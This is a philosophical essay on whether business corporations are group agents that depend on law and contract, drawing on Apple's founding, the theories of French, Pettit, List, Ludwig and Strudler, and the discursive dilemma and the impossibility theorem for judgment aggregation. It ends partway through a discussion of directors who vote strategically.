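# Corporations as Group Agents That Depend on Law and Contract

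## Firms, corporations and group agents: the terms of the question

A business corporation is a legal entity that people create by registering it under a statute. It can own property, owe money, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Anything the law treats this way is a legal person. Some philosophers hold that an incorporated business is often an agent too, with aims and a picture of its surroundings that belong to it and not merely to the people inside it. Others, especially in economics and law, commonly hold that a business is only a set of contracts linking individuals (a "nexus of contracts"), and that talk of what it wants is shorthand. The case is hard because outside sources, namely statutes, courts and contracts, supply the business's legal existence, its hold on its property and much of its decision procedure.

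Apple, for example, began as a partnership. Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne signed a partnership agreement in 1976, which is pictured in *Here's What Happened to Apple's Third Co-Founder* (Rothman, 2016). According to Applefritter's *Apple Partnership Agreement*, the contract is dated April 1, gave Jobs and Wozniak 45 percent each and Wayne 10, and set out each partner's role. The partnership designed and sold the Apple I, a single-board computer for hobbyists. Apple was incorporated under California law on January 3, 1977, according to an early company document that the Computer History Museum has put online (Apple, 2017). According to a business plan from the same archive, a new member had put in $250,000 by then (Apple, 2019).

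The State of California gave Apple its legal personality. A state statute also supplied the rules by which its shareholders and directors voted, wherever the founders had written none themselves. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (Micheler and Chim, 2025) describes an English equivalent, the Model Articles, a ready-made set of decision rules that founders can use instead of drafting their own. Apple also depended on contracts. It was soon selling through more than 180 dealerships, and it could hardly have relied on so many strangers, or they on it, if no court would enforce their agreements.

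### The firm and the corporation

"Apple" refers to two things in that story. One is a firm, which is a working organisation of people, routines, roles and policies directed at some business. The other is a corporation, the legal entity that registration created. An incorporated firm is a firm together with its corporation.

A firm is easily confused with the corporation it becomes. Apple stated that it "commenced business on January 3, 1977", but in the same passage said that about 200 Apple I computers were sold in total between January 1976 and January 1977, some by the partnership and some, after incorporation, by the company. The corporation did begin business on the stated date, but the firm had already been operating for about a year.

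Micheler and Chim base their account of company law on this distinction, which they defend against two critics of the theory that firms are real entities. In their account, a firm has a structure of shared routines, procedures and culture, much of it unwritten. New recruits adapt to this structure and teach it to later ones, so it persists as shareholders, directors and staff come and go. The corporation is a legal vehicle that lets such an organisation hold property and make contracts under one permanent name. Micheler and Chim concede that some corporations have no organisation behind them, since people in the UK may set up a company for any lawful purpose, including purposes that don't require one.

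Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, uses "corporation", "firm" and "company" as synonyms, since the differences matter little for his purposes. He mentions legal features that distinguish a business corporation, such as the rule that shareholders may sell their shares but may not withdraw their capital, but sets them aside because he thinks his argument holds equally for clubs, churches and universities. That suggests he has something closer to the firm in mind. Yet one of his examples depends on law. When authorised officers sign a loan agreement, the company owes the money, and convention and law together prevent disaffected shareholders from escaping the debt by claiming that the officers misread the company's intention. So the sentence "corporations are agents" may be about the organisation, the legal entity or both, and evidence for one reading may well be no evidence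 for another.

Unincorporated firms also depend on law. Apple's founders had a contract before they incorporated, and partnership law supported it. Apple's own papers date the partnership to January 1976, some three months before the written agreement. The dates need not conflict, because in English law a partnership needs no registration and arises from how people do business, and American law is similar. Incorporation changed the kind and amount of outside support the firm already had.

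### What counts as an agent

The usual starting point is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They define agents in general and then ask whether any groups qualify, instead of devising a special definition for groups. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) recommends this approach as the more economical one.

Their model agent is a small robot. Pettit imagines it standing six inches high on a table among half a dozen bottles, with wheels, little arms, and swiveling, bug-like eyes on stems. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls over to it and sets it upright; when all the bottles are standing, it does nothing. A photograph of a fallen bottle can fool it, it can't do its job in the dark, and it may knock a bottle to the floor if the bottle is too near the edge.

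Pettit calls this robot an agent because it represents how things are, has an aim, and acts on its surroundings to further that aim in light of its representations. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives the same requirements in terms of beliefs, desires and a capacity to act on them. The "beliefs" here can simply be internal states that track the surroundings and steer behaviour. Pettit also requires reliability, but only in normal conditions, so the robot's failures in the dark do not disqualify it. Cats, dogs and birds easily meet these requirements.

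The requirements for agency are modest, but some things do not meet them. A sunflower turns reliably towards the sun, but Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, denies that this makes it an agent, because an agent must pursue its goal through larger changes in circumstances than the changing angle of the sun. The robot meets this condition, since it adjusts to the size, shape, distance and direction of each bottle. The thermostat is harder to classify because it has something like a belief about the temperature, a target, and a means of reaching it. List allows that it might count as an agent in a very basic sense, but he sees little point in calling it one when a plain mechanical explanation is available. Sceptics about corporate agency say much the same of firms. They argue that once we have described the people and their contracts, nothing remains for the word "agent" to explain.

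A group agent is a group organised so that the group as a whole, and not only its members, meets the conditions for being an agent. Acting together is not enough. Pettit describes some people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. They share a goal, coordinate, and succeed. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if a life raft had been lying on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with.

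A company, a church or a club is different, on Pettit's view, because it has standing procedures for working out what to do in situations that its founders did not foresee. The philosopher Peter French called these procedures a decision structure, meaning the rules and roles by which an organisation reaches decisions that count as its own. If an organisation has such a structure, there is, at least roughly, a fact about how it would change course if its circumstances changed, and that fact holds even when its personnel change. The lasting structure that Micheler and Chim describe is only part of what Pettit requires, because a set of routines might outlive everyone who followed it and still not respond to changes in circumstances, as with some ceremonies.

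The definition is deliberately thin and leaves out consciousness and moral responsibility, which people often associate with agency. List defines agency by how a system functions, which leaves open whether the system has experiences, and he tentatively argues that group agents have none. To be morally responsible, he holds, an entity must also be able to judge its options right or wrong and respond to that judgment, and it must have the relevant information and control over the choice. A cat is an agent but meets too few of these conditions to bear moral blame.

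Legal rights are also a separate matter, because they depend on what a legal system grants. Roman slaves and women in Victorian Britain lacked full legal personality, as Micheler and Chim point out, but they were clearly agents. Conversely, a company that someone registers but never uses has legal personality but does nothing. Whether a group has a certificate of incorporation is therefore not, on its own, evidence of whether it is an agent.

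### Scaffolds and four kinds of dependence

A scaffold here is a structure outside an entity that gives it, or maintains in it, a capacity it would otherwise lack. A trellis does this for a climbing rose, and statutes, courts and public registers do it for a firm. Without them, the firm could not own a warehouse in its own name or bind itself to a ten-year lease that outlasts the people who signed it. Some scaffolds are removed once the work is finished, while others have to stay in place.

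A firm may depend on outsiders to create it, to maintain it, to give it its aims, or to refrain from overriding it. Much confusion comes from running these four kinds of dependence together. The fourfold distinction is new to this report; List, Pettit, Micheler and Chim do not draw it.

A corporation's origin is how it came to exist. Apple exists as a corporation because founders and officials went through a procedure in California in January 1977. Such an origin is compatible with a good deal of independence afterwards. List compares this to parents, who do much to make their children the people they become, even though the grown child is an agent distinct from them.

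Upkeep concerns what outsiders must keep doing for a company to continue to exist. A British company's legal personality ends when its entry is removed from the national register at Companies House. Its directors must keep the entry up to date, but the register belongs to the state, and people outside the company have to maintain it.

A company's aims can depend on law, as they once clearly did in England. A company had to state its objects in its founding document, and a contract outside those objects was void, so a company formed only to brew beer could not validly take up shipping, even if its directors thought the trade promising. Founders got round the rule by listing every object they could think of, and in time the legislature removed its effect. The law still constrains a company's aims, though much less than before. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success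 of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, but lets them judge in good faith what success is.

A court can override a company's board by ordering the company to be wound up, but most companies never face such an order. When an outsider could intervene and does not, the firm still decides by its own procedure, although the threat of intervention may well influence what it decides.

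These four probably do not matter equally. If an outsider chose all of a firm's aims and corrected all its decisions, it would be natural to call the outsider the agent and the firm an instrument, but it would be odd to conclude this only because an official once accepted a form.

The same distinctions apply to a newer sort of organised group. A multi-agent AI system consists of several instances of an AI model that divide a task and exchange messages. One instance might draw up a plan, others carry out pieces of it, and another check the results. A developer writes the code and instructions, called orchestration, that assign the roles, route the messages and combine the results. Engineers call each instance an "agent", but this usage doesn't imply that an instance or the whole system is an agent by the definition above. List, who has compared firms with AI systems in general, remarks that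 computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have tended to examine how the parts interact, and less often whether the whole is an agent. Such a system can depend on its developer in all four ways at once, since the same company may build it, run it, set its task and switch it off.

We need to answer three questions from the evidence, first on firms and then on AI systems. The first is whether there is an agent at all. An organisation qualifies only if it tracks its circumstances and pursues its aims through many changes in them, and if describing it as an agent explains something that an account of its members and their contracts does not. The second is whether the agent is the firm or the corporation. Apple's first year suggests that it is the firm, which was selling computers before it was incorporated. But one case cannot settle the matter, and perhaps a firm can do so little without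 some legal form that only the two together qualify. The third is whether dependence on outsiders counts against agency, which depends largely on the kind and degree of dependence. A board that picks its own strategy under voting rules it did not write is in a very different position from a subsidiary whose parent company dictates each decision, even if the two companies' entries in the register look exactly alike.

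## Philosophical arguments: can contracts and rules make an agent?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that firms depend on people following rules and keeping contracts, and that outsiders wrote many of the rules. They disagree about whether people, rules and contracts can together form an agent. Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that they can, and philosophers still debate his account.

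### Rules that make a person's act the firm's act

French's full name for the decision structure is the corporate internal decision structure. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, describes it as an organisational flow chart, which specifies people's roles, and a statement of the corporation's fundamental policies. French holds that when an employee's act carries out a policy and follows the procedural rules, the corporation has acted intentionally and for its own reasons.

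French imagines three executives of Gulf Oil deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They have many papers from lower-level staff, including factual reports, contingency plans and departmental position papers. Each executive may also have a private motive for voting yes, such as the hope of a promotion. On French's account, these motives may explain the votes, but the company's own reasons for joining lie in the policy that the decision carried out. If one of the three then moved company money into his own bank account, that would be his act alone, since no policy or procedure called for it.

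Strudler objects that a decision structure matters only if it has authority over the people it names, and that French never explains where this authority comes from. He imagines drawing up a chart for an organisation consisting of Boris Johnson, the reader and himself, with a policy that gives him discretion to commit crimes. If he then painted graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, his act would fit the chart and the policy, but it would be silly to say that the three of them did it.

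The example refutes the idea that a document alone could make an agent. But French can reply that a decision structure has to be in use. Nobody consulted Johnson's chart, reported to anyone under it or changed course because of it. A real company's rules, written and unwritten, guide what hundreds of people do each day.

Strudler's other example is harder to answer. Gustav trims trees at Volkswagen as an employee. Volkswagen dismisses him, he sets up his own business, and Volkswagen hires that business to trim the same trees. If French ties corporate acts to employment, the trimming is Volkswagen's act before the change but not afterwards, though Gustav does the same work under the same direction. Strudler finds this arbitrary, and it probably is. The example shows that French has no good account of where a firm ends, but an agent can exist without a sharp boundary.

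A more serious gap for the question of agency is that French's test covers only whether an act follows the rules. A firm could follow its rules while ignoring what happens around it. Philip Pettit's conditions address this gap.

### Pettit's two kinds of reliability

Pettit requires that a group's judgments reliably follow the evidence, and that its actions reliably follow its judgments. Take a brewery whose sales reports show that its customers have switched from bottles to cans. If the board never reads the reports, or reads them and still believes that bottles sell best, the brewery fails the first condition. If the board accepts the reports and decides to switch to cans, but nobody tells the plant, which keeps bottling, the brewery fails the second. Every firm fails sometimes, but it can still meet both conditions if its procedures usually get information to the people who decide and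 decisions to the people who carry them out.

Neither condition requires an agent to create its own procedures. A board can weigh sales reports just as well under the state's default voting rules as under its own. An agent's aims may also come from outside, it seems, since Pettit counts his bottle-righting robot as an agent even though somebody must have given it its aim. But if a parent company dictates every decision, the subsidiary acts on the parent's judgments rather than its own, so it fails the second condition.

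Pettit also claims that firms, unlike the robot, can speak for themselves and that other people can hold them to what they say. He calls such agents conversable. When they speak for themselves, they give up certain excuses. Suppose a market analyst predicts that the brewery will buy a farmer's barley this autumn, and it doesn't. The analyst can plead that he misread the brewery's intentions, or that the brewery changed its mind. But if an authorised buyer announces on the brewery's behalf that it intends to buy, the brewery can't later plead that it misread its own intentions. If the buyer promises that it will buy, the brewery can't plead a change of mind either. Pettit argues that firms bind themselves in these ways, as individuals do.

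A sceptic can rightly answer that the buyer spoke the words and the law created the debt, but the promise also affects what people do inside the brewery. People who may never have met the buyer have to set money aside, make room in the store and turn down a cheaper seller. When the promise has these effects, the brewery's word guides its conduct. If a company's promises have no such effects and it simply pays damages whenever anyone sues, the law may explain nearly everything it does about them. Pettit's claim therefore fits some firms much better than others.

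Another question is how such a group gets started. Pettit describes individuals who form one by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how a collection of people could take that step unless it were already an agent.

One possible answer is that the individuals take the step. People can act jointly without forming a lasting group agent, as Pettit's rescuers on the beach do, so they can jointly agree on a chair, an agenda and a way of voting. The group agent forms later, once the procedure has begun to work. Founders often don't even need to devise the procedure, because a statute supplies one. Outside rules therefore make it easier to understand how a firm could become an agent, even though they seem to count against its independence.

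### The nexus-of-contracts argument

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the best-known argument on the other side in 1976. Gindis, in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, quotes them closely. They define the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts among individuals. To ask what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has a social responsibility, is in their view "seriously misleading", because it treats the firm as a person. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

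1. A firm consists of contracts among individuals, linked through an artificial legal entity.
2. The individuals have purposes and act on them. Contracts and legal entities do not.
3. What people call the firm's behaviour is an equilibrium, in which the individuals' conflicting objectives come into balance within the contracts, as they do in a market.
4. Therefore the firm itself has no purposes and does not act.

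Jensen and Meckling still accepted that economists could treat a firm as if it were a single wealth-maximiser when explaining prices. But they warned against taking this shorthand literally, and in 1983 they wrote that a firm can no more be responsible "than can a lump of coal". Legal scholars took up the warning enthusiastically. Stephen Bainbridge, for example, objects that treating the corporation as a thing in its own right is reification.

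Pettit replies that trees and humans both consist of cells, yet only humans are agents. A thing's material does not determine whether it is an agent, because the same kind of material can be organised in very different ways. No single cell in a human body has a purpose in the sense that the human does. So even if no contract has a purpose, it doesn't follow that a firm consisting of contracts has none.

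This shows that the conclusion does not follow from the first two premises. The argument would be valid if the second premise meant that *only* individuals can have purposes, and Jensen and Meckling do seem to believe this. But then the premise would already contain the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will want a separate argument for the premise.

The reply does not show that any firm is an agent, because a firm might be like a tree, which is not an agent. To show that a firm is an agent, as a human is, one has to look at how it is organised and whether it meets Pettit's two conditions.

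The reply does not refute the third premise, which is the most interesting of the three because it is about how firms behave rather than what they consist of. A market also consists of contracts among people with purposes, and it responds to events. When frost kills part of the coffee crop, the price goes up and people drink less coffee. We can explain this without supposing that the market wanted to save coffee. If firms adjust only in this way, then Jensen and Meckling are right about them, regardless of the argument about cells.

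Some firms may well be like markets, perhaps a set of dentists who share a receptionist and a lease. But most companies with a working board, unlike a market, have a procedure for considering and rejecting proposals, and someone who can make promises on the company's behalf. The board's decision is in a sense one more equilibrium among individuals, as Jensen and Meckling could say, but it then directs people who had no part in the bargaining, which nothing in the coffee market does.

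Gindis instead objects that Jensen and Meckling need the legal entity they dismiss. In their account, workers, lenders and suppliers each make a contract with the legal entity, whereas other economic accounts of the firm put a human being or group in that central position. The entity can be a party to these contracts only if it can have rights and duties, but Jensen and Meckling insist that all rights and duties belong to individuals. Gindis would resolve this by returning to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, so that a company can have legal rights and duties without being assumed to have a mind.

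### Are a firm's beliefs a figure of speech?

In "Social Objects" (1976), the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that people are plainly speaking metaphorically when they say that groups have beliefs and attitudes or make decisions. They are talking indirectly about the groups' members. On his account, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most workers are determined to resist it.

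Quinton makes one claim about what speakers mean and another about what groups are. Psychologists can test the first, and Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues did so in "The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents" (2014). In their first experiment, participants were sometimes willing to attribute a mental state to a group as a whole but not to any of its members. This is a problem for Quinton's claim about meaning. If "the company believes it" were only an indirect way of saying that most of its members believe it, nobody should accept the first statement and reject the second.

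The second experiment used brain imaging. Participants read statements about the mental states of groups and individuals, and in another task they predicted what groups and individuals would do. In brain regions that are active when people think about other people's minds, the researchers found no difference in the degree of activation between groups and individuals. National Law Review's *Corporations as a Person*, which advises trial lawyers on how to present companies to a jury, cites this finding as support for the idea that people understand corporations with the same "theories of mind" they apply to individuals.

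The imaging result is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because failing to find a difference in activation does not show that there is none, and because a metaphor might well draw on the same regions as literal speech. For example, a person who reads that the sea is angry may think about anger in the ordinary way.

Neither experiment tests the second part of Quinton's view, so he could still be right about groups even though he was probably wrong about what people mean. People attribute minds very freely. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly all of them described the shapes as chasing, hiding and bullying, but nobody concludes from this that triangles are agents. Tang and Gray find in *Do Companies Think and Feel?* that people attribute experiences to organisations as well as thoughts and plans. If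 such attributions were good evidence about what groups are like, they would count against Christian List, who defends group agency but doubts that groups experience anything.

### Ludwig's reduction

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig offers a more careful way of doing without corporate minds. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) gives what he calls a deflationary account of how people talk about corporate agency. It starts from status functions, which things have only because people collectively accept that they have them. A banknote, for example, can pay a debt only because people accept it as money. Some status functions belong to people and can be performed only by acting intentionally, and Ludwig calls these status roles. Treasurer is one such role, since a treasurer who signs cheques must do so intentionally.

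On this view, when the treasurer signs a loan agreement and everyone says that the company has borrowed money, the only act is the treasurer's. Her signature counts as the company's because people accept her role, so no second agent is needed to do the borrowing. Strudler reports that Ludwig reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, that there is no theoretical reason to postulate an entity beyond the individual members.

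This is more than Quinton offered. It explains how a company can borrow money although most of its members know nothing about it, and why the company's debts remain after the treasurer leaves, since the role passes to someone else.

Defenders of group agency can accept much of this. List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot change unless something about the members changes too. Strudler compares this to a tomato, whose colour cannot change without some change in its molecules. So List and Pettit don't believe in a second agent behind the treasurer either. They claim that the members, organised in a certain way, amount to an agent. Showing that a person carries out every corporate act doesn't refute this claim, just as tracing arm movements through nerves and muscles doesn't show that people don't wave.

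Ludwig disagrees with List and Pettit about how to explain what a corporation does. Suppose a lender wants to know whether the brewery will repay if beer sales fall. Ludwig would direct the lender to the people in the relevant roles and what those roles require of them. List and Pettit would direct the lender to the brewery's aims, its view of its finances and its record of doing what it decides. If the second answer only abbreviates the first, Ludwig has the stronger position. But if the brewery would repay under many different arrangements of roles and people, an account of only the actual arrangement omits that fact, which the lender would want to know. Pettit also uses a puzzle about majority voting, the discursive dilemma, to argue that a group's judgments can differ from those its members hold individually, so a lender who interviewed every director could still be wrong about the brewery's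 view.

Ludwig can also describe each of the other arrangements individually. The two sides may then disagree mainly about whether a pattern that holds across many arrangements should count as real.

### Strudler: the agent is smaller than the corporation

Strudler grants for the sake of argument that group agents exist and are distinct from their members, but he denies that a large, publicly traded corporation is one. In 2000, he and William Laufer argued that employees' acts could be the corporation's own, a view he now renounces.

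Strudler's main case is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. Managers had engineers build devices that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and made its exhaust look cleaner than it was. Strudler asks which people make up the group agent that did this. If it was the managers, then blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them, and the corporate agent is redundant. So the agent has to include the ordinary employees as well. But most of them fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch, and nobody told them about the fraud or consulted them on it.

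He compares them to the crew of a captured ship. Three pirates enslave the rowers, agree among themselves to sail south, and turn the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The pirates may form a group agent, but it would be odd to say that everyone on board turned the ship, and even odder to include the prisoners in the brig or the parrots. Strudler argues that people belong to a group agent only if their wills connect in a suitable way with its goals or plans.

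The connection Pettit offers is that ordinary members commit themselves to rally behind what the corporation's spokespersons say. Strudler doubts that many employees have done this. A Volkswagen electrician who accepts an order to rewire a room has hardly promised to stand behind the company's choice of tyre supplier. Someone at a weapons manufacturer may join protests against the company at the weekend and return to work on Monday because she needs the wages. Strudler calls such workers alienated, and he thinks most workers in large corporations are like this. He also considers an account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which it is enough for employees to cooperate with rules that others set. Strudler replies that Gustav the tree-trimmer, who is an outsider, cooperates with the rules in the same way.

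The objection is strong against Pettit's own wording, but the two reliability conditions don't seem to need a commitment of this kind. For the brewery's actions to follow its judgments, the people on the bottling line have to stop bottling when the decision reaches them, whether out of loyalty or for the wages. A defender of corporate agency can therefore keep the conditions without requiring the promise, though this gives a less flattering picture of corporate life.

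The comparison with cells also helps here. A person's liver takes no part in deciding to cross the road, but it is still part of the person who crosses. Strudler would say that employees are not cells, and that nobody should count a person as part of a wrongdoer without some act of her will. This is attractive as a principle about blame, but it doesn't follow that an agent can include people only if they endorse what it does. Strudler is writing about moral agency, which requires more than agency does. *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) discusses one further requirement that some accounts set for moral agency, a capacity for attitudes such as guilt and indignation.

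The charge of redundancy is also weaker than it looks. At any one moment, a firm's decisions may be just its managers' decisions. But over twenty years, new managers replace the old ones, and if the firm's policies and decision-making methods persist, "the managers" and "the firm" refer to different things. How much those policies and methods persist is an empirical question, and Strudler gives no evidence either way.

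In *The free will of corporations* (2014), Kendy Hess responds to the related objection that corporations cannot be moral agents because they are in effect puppets of outside forces. She argues that some corporations act from their own "actional springs", the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's phrase for the states from which an agent's actions arise.

A corporation's aims and beliefs can reasonably be called "its own" if they now change in response to its experience and reasoning, and then guide what it does. The corporation need not have created them from nothing, since no human meets that standard either. A firm that revises its strategy after a bad year would pass this test, even if most of its staff dislike the new strategy, whereas a subsidiary run wholly by its parent would be something like a puppet.

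Hess's reply does not answer all of Strudler's argument. Strudler also points out that a huge company may contain several group agents, perhaps one in accounting and another in research, and that none of them need coincide with the whole company. Nothing in French, Pettit or Hess rules this out. Pettit's conditions might fit Volkswagen's engine division better than they fit Volkswagen. So the agent could be the firm, the corporation or some organised part of the firm, and which of them qualifies may differ from company to company.

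### Agency without rights

Pettit argues that even if firms are agents and can be held responsible for what they do, they don't have a claim to rights in the way human beings do, because they exist and act only through their members. In his view, legislators should give firms whatever rights serve people and may withhold the rest. For example, a company may own a warehouse because people are better off if companies can own warehouses.

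This seems inconsistent with his reply to the nexus argument, where he held that humans' dependence on their cells is no reason to deny that they are agents. Nobody thinks that this dependence takes away their rights either. Depending on other people doesn't take away rights either, since newborn babies cannot survive without others and still have rights.

Pettit could answer that members are unlike cells because they have interests of their own. If a company's right to spend money on elections leaves citizens with less say, they are worse off, whereas no cell has a complaint against the person it belongs to. This is a good reason to put members and other people first when their interests conflict with a firm's, but it doesn't show that the firm has no claims.

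A firm would have no rights of its own if nothing could go well or badly for it in the way that matters morally. If List is right that groups have no experiences, closing a company may harm its workers, owners and customers but cannot hurt the company. That would explain why the company has no rights of its own, and its dependence would have little to do with it. The bottle-righting robot fits this explanation. It is an agent with no members to depend on, and hardly anyone would say that it has rights.

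With that premise added, Pettit's position is stable, because being an agent is not enough for having rights. Without it, his own account of conversable firms makes the position harder to defend. Gindis notes that List and Pettit have a "performative" conception of personhood, which concerns the role someone plays in public and not what goes on inside. A firm that makes promises, answers complaints and holds others to their word plays much of that role. Anyone who thinks that playing it earns a person rights will want a reason for excluding the firm, and the firm's dependence on its members is a weak one.

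## Formal results: when a board's judgment differs from its members'

Pettit claims that a lender could interview every director and still be wrong about the company's view. His claim rests on the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors must decide whether to repair a plant. They all accept that the company should repair it if and only if the plant is unsafe and the company can afford the work.

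| | Is the plant unsafe? | Is repair affordable? | Should the company repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's answers are consistent with one another. But if the board adopts the majority answer to each question, it holds that the plant is unsafe, that the company can afford to repair it, and that the company should not repair it.

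The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found the pattern in courts, where a majority of three judges can find that there was a valid contract, a majority that the defendant broke it, and a majority that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, showed that the problem goes well beyond courts. In one of their examples, the employees of a company they own together are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each of these reasons, but every employee opposes the sacrifice because each doubts a different one.

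How often the majority answers conflict depends on the directors' opinions. In the plant case a director can consistently hold only four combinations of answers: those of A, B and C, and "no" to everything. A three-member board's answers conflict only when one director agrees with A, one with B and one with C. Two directors who agreed with A would approve the repair, and without any such director the board could not get a majority for both reasons. If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four opinions, independently of the others, this happens in 6 of 64 possible cases, or 9.4% of the time. On the same assumption the figure is about 15% for five directors and 20% for nine, and it approaches 25% for very large boards. Real directors read the same engineer's report and talk to one another, so their opinions are not independent, and the true rate could be much lower.

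The clash can also develop over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes affect the answer. Any company that records its decisions in minutes is in a similar position.

### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the board just needs a better rule than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that a very wide class of rules fails. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, such as "the plant is unsafe" and "repair is affordable", together with the conjunction of the two and its negation. In the plant case the conjunction amounts to "repair". They ask for a rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's and meets six conditions:

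- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of opinions, provided each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed (as defined below).
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which members hold which opinions, so if B and C swapped all their answers, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
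- Completeness: for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- Consistency: the group never accepts both.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts whatever follows logically from the things it accepts.

No rule meets all six, as the case of the three directors shows. Two of them accept "unsafe", two accept "affordable" and two accept "don't repair". Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two, and systematicity means the rule must treat equally supported propositions alike, so the board accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, "unsafe" and "affordable" together commit it to repairing, which contradicts "don't repair". If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "repair", since it has not accepted the negation. But "repair" implies "unsafe", which the board has not accepted. The proof is simpler for a board with an even number of directors, because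 opinions can split equally for and against the repair, and the rule must then accept both or neither.

The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule, to unanimity, and even to a rule under which the smaller side wins.

### Ways out

Real boards do reach consistent decisions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit ask what a group would have to do if it dropped each one in turn.

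A group can give up universal domain and hope that its members' opinions converge. If C also decided that the repair was unaffordable, the majority answers would be yes, no and no, the same as B's. Majority voting gives consistent answers for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. The group then adopts the opinions of the person in the middle, but nobody can guarantee that such a line exists.

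A group can instead give up anonymity and let one or a few people decide. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies do this implicitly, by trusting their directors to keep the body consistent whatever the members think, unless the shareholders revolt. This helps the shareholders, but the three directors still have to settle the matter among themselves.

Giving up completeness means requiring more than a bare majority. With k questions, a majority larger than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The plant case has three questions, so more than two thirds of the board must agree, which means all three directors. The directors aren't unanimous on any question, so the board would have no view on safety, cost or repair, and the plant would presumably keep running as it is. List and Pettit think most groups that needed this much agreement would get nothing done. They reject giving up consistency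 or deductive closure because judgments lacking either one could hardly guide action.

The remaining condition to relax is systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote only on whether the plant is unsafe and whether repair is affordable, and the decision follows from the two results. The board resolves to repair, although only A believes it should. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the repair and reject it. The board then has to drop "unsafe" or "affordable" to stay consistent, and the vote doesn't settle which. List and Pettit admit that nothing in the propositions marks some of them as premises, and that people will often disagree about which ones are. Pettit has also favoured a looser method, in which the members see that their votes clash and then discuss which judgment to give up.

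Two boards whose directors hold identical opinions can make opposite decisions because they follow different procedures. This is a problem for Quinton's view that a group's belief is just the belief of all or most of its members. But it doesn't show that a board is an agent. A pocket calculator could apply the premise-based rule to three people's answers and give a verdict that two of them reject, and nobody would call the calculator an agent. To be an agent, the company must also meet Pettit's two reliability conditions.

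Some scholars take the same results as evidence against group agents. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, notes that positive political theorists, who use formal models of individual choice to study politics, typically conclude from such voting problems that groups are not rational decision-makers. The theorem is compatible with either reading, because it shows only that a group can't be fully rational while treating all its members alike and all its questions alike. Some groups may become rational by treating members or questions differently, while others remain inconsistent.

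### When the law supplies the voting rule

A company's voting rules often come from a statute or from its articles of association, the rulebook its founders adopted. Suppose one of these requires the board to vote on the reasons for a decision and follow the result. The board resolves to repair the plant, although B and C think it shouldn't. Is this judgment the board's own, or is it a product of the law?

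It would be odd to call the judgment the law's, since the legislators had no opinion about this plant. They supplied only a procedure for combining the directors' answers. With that procedure fixed, the decision still depends on what the directors think. Of the 64 possible combinations of their opinions, the premise-based rule leads to repair in 16 and to no repair in 48. If A had thought the plant safe, the same statute would have produced the opposite decision. But if a safety regulator orders the repair, the company has to repair the plant in all 64 cases. The judgment is then the regulator's, because the regulator has made the decision itself, even if the board records it as a resolution.

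The choice of rule still affects some results. A direct vote on the repair would lead to repair in only 10 of the 64 combinations, so a legislature that imposes the premise-based rule changes the result in six, exactly those in which the dilemma arises. But the legislature has decided only which of the directors' opinions take priority. The board still makes its own judgments, as does a person whose teachers taught her to settle the reasons before the conclusion.

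In an intermediate case, the articles might give the last word on every question to a director whom the parent company appoints. Formally this is a procedure, and it satisfies every condition of the theorem except anonymity. But the other two directors' opinions have no effect on the result, and if the appointee takes instructions, the board's judgments are really the parent's. For a judgment to be the board's, the result has to depend on what its directors conclude for themselves, not just on somebody's opinions.

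An outsider can also dictate which considerations count. List and Pettit mention trusts, prize committees and public bodies that must apply principles set by someone else. If a statute required companies to repair any unsafe plant regardless of cost, the board would still judge whether this plant was unsafe, and its members' opinions would lead to repair in 32 of the 64 combinations. But the board could no longer weigh safety against money, because the legislature would have set that part of its aims.

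### Directors who vote strategically

All of this assumes that the directors vote as they believe. The political philosopher Lars Moen thinks they often have reason not to, and bases a case against group agents on this point in *Eliminating group agency* (2023). In the plant example, B believes the plant is unsafe but opposes the repair. Under the premise-based procedure, B can stop the repair by falsely voting that the plant is safe, and C can stop it by falsely voting that the company can't afford it.

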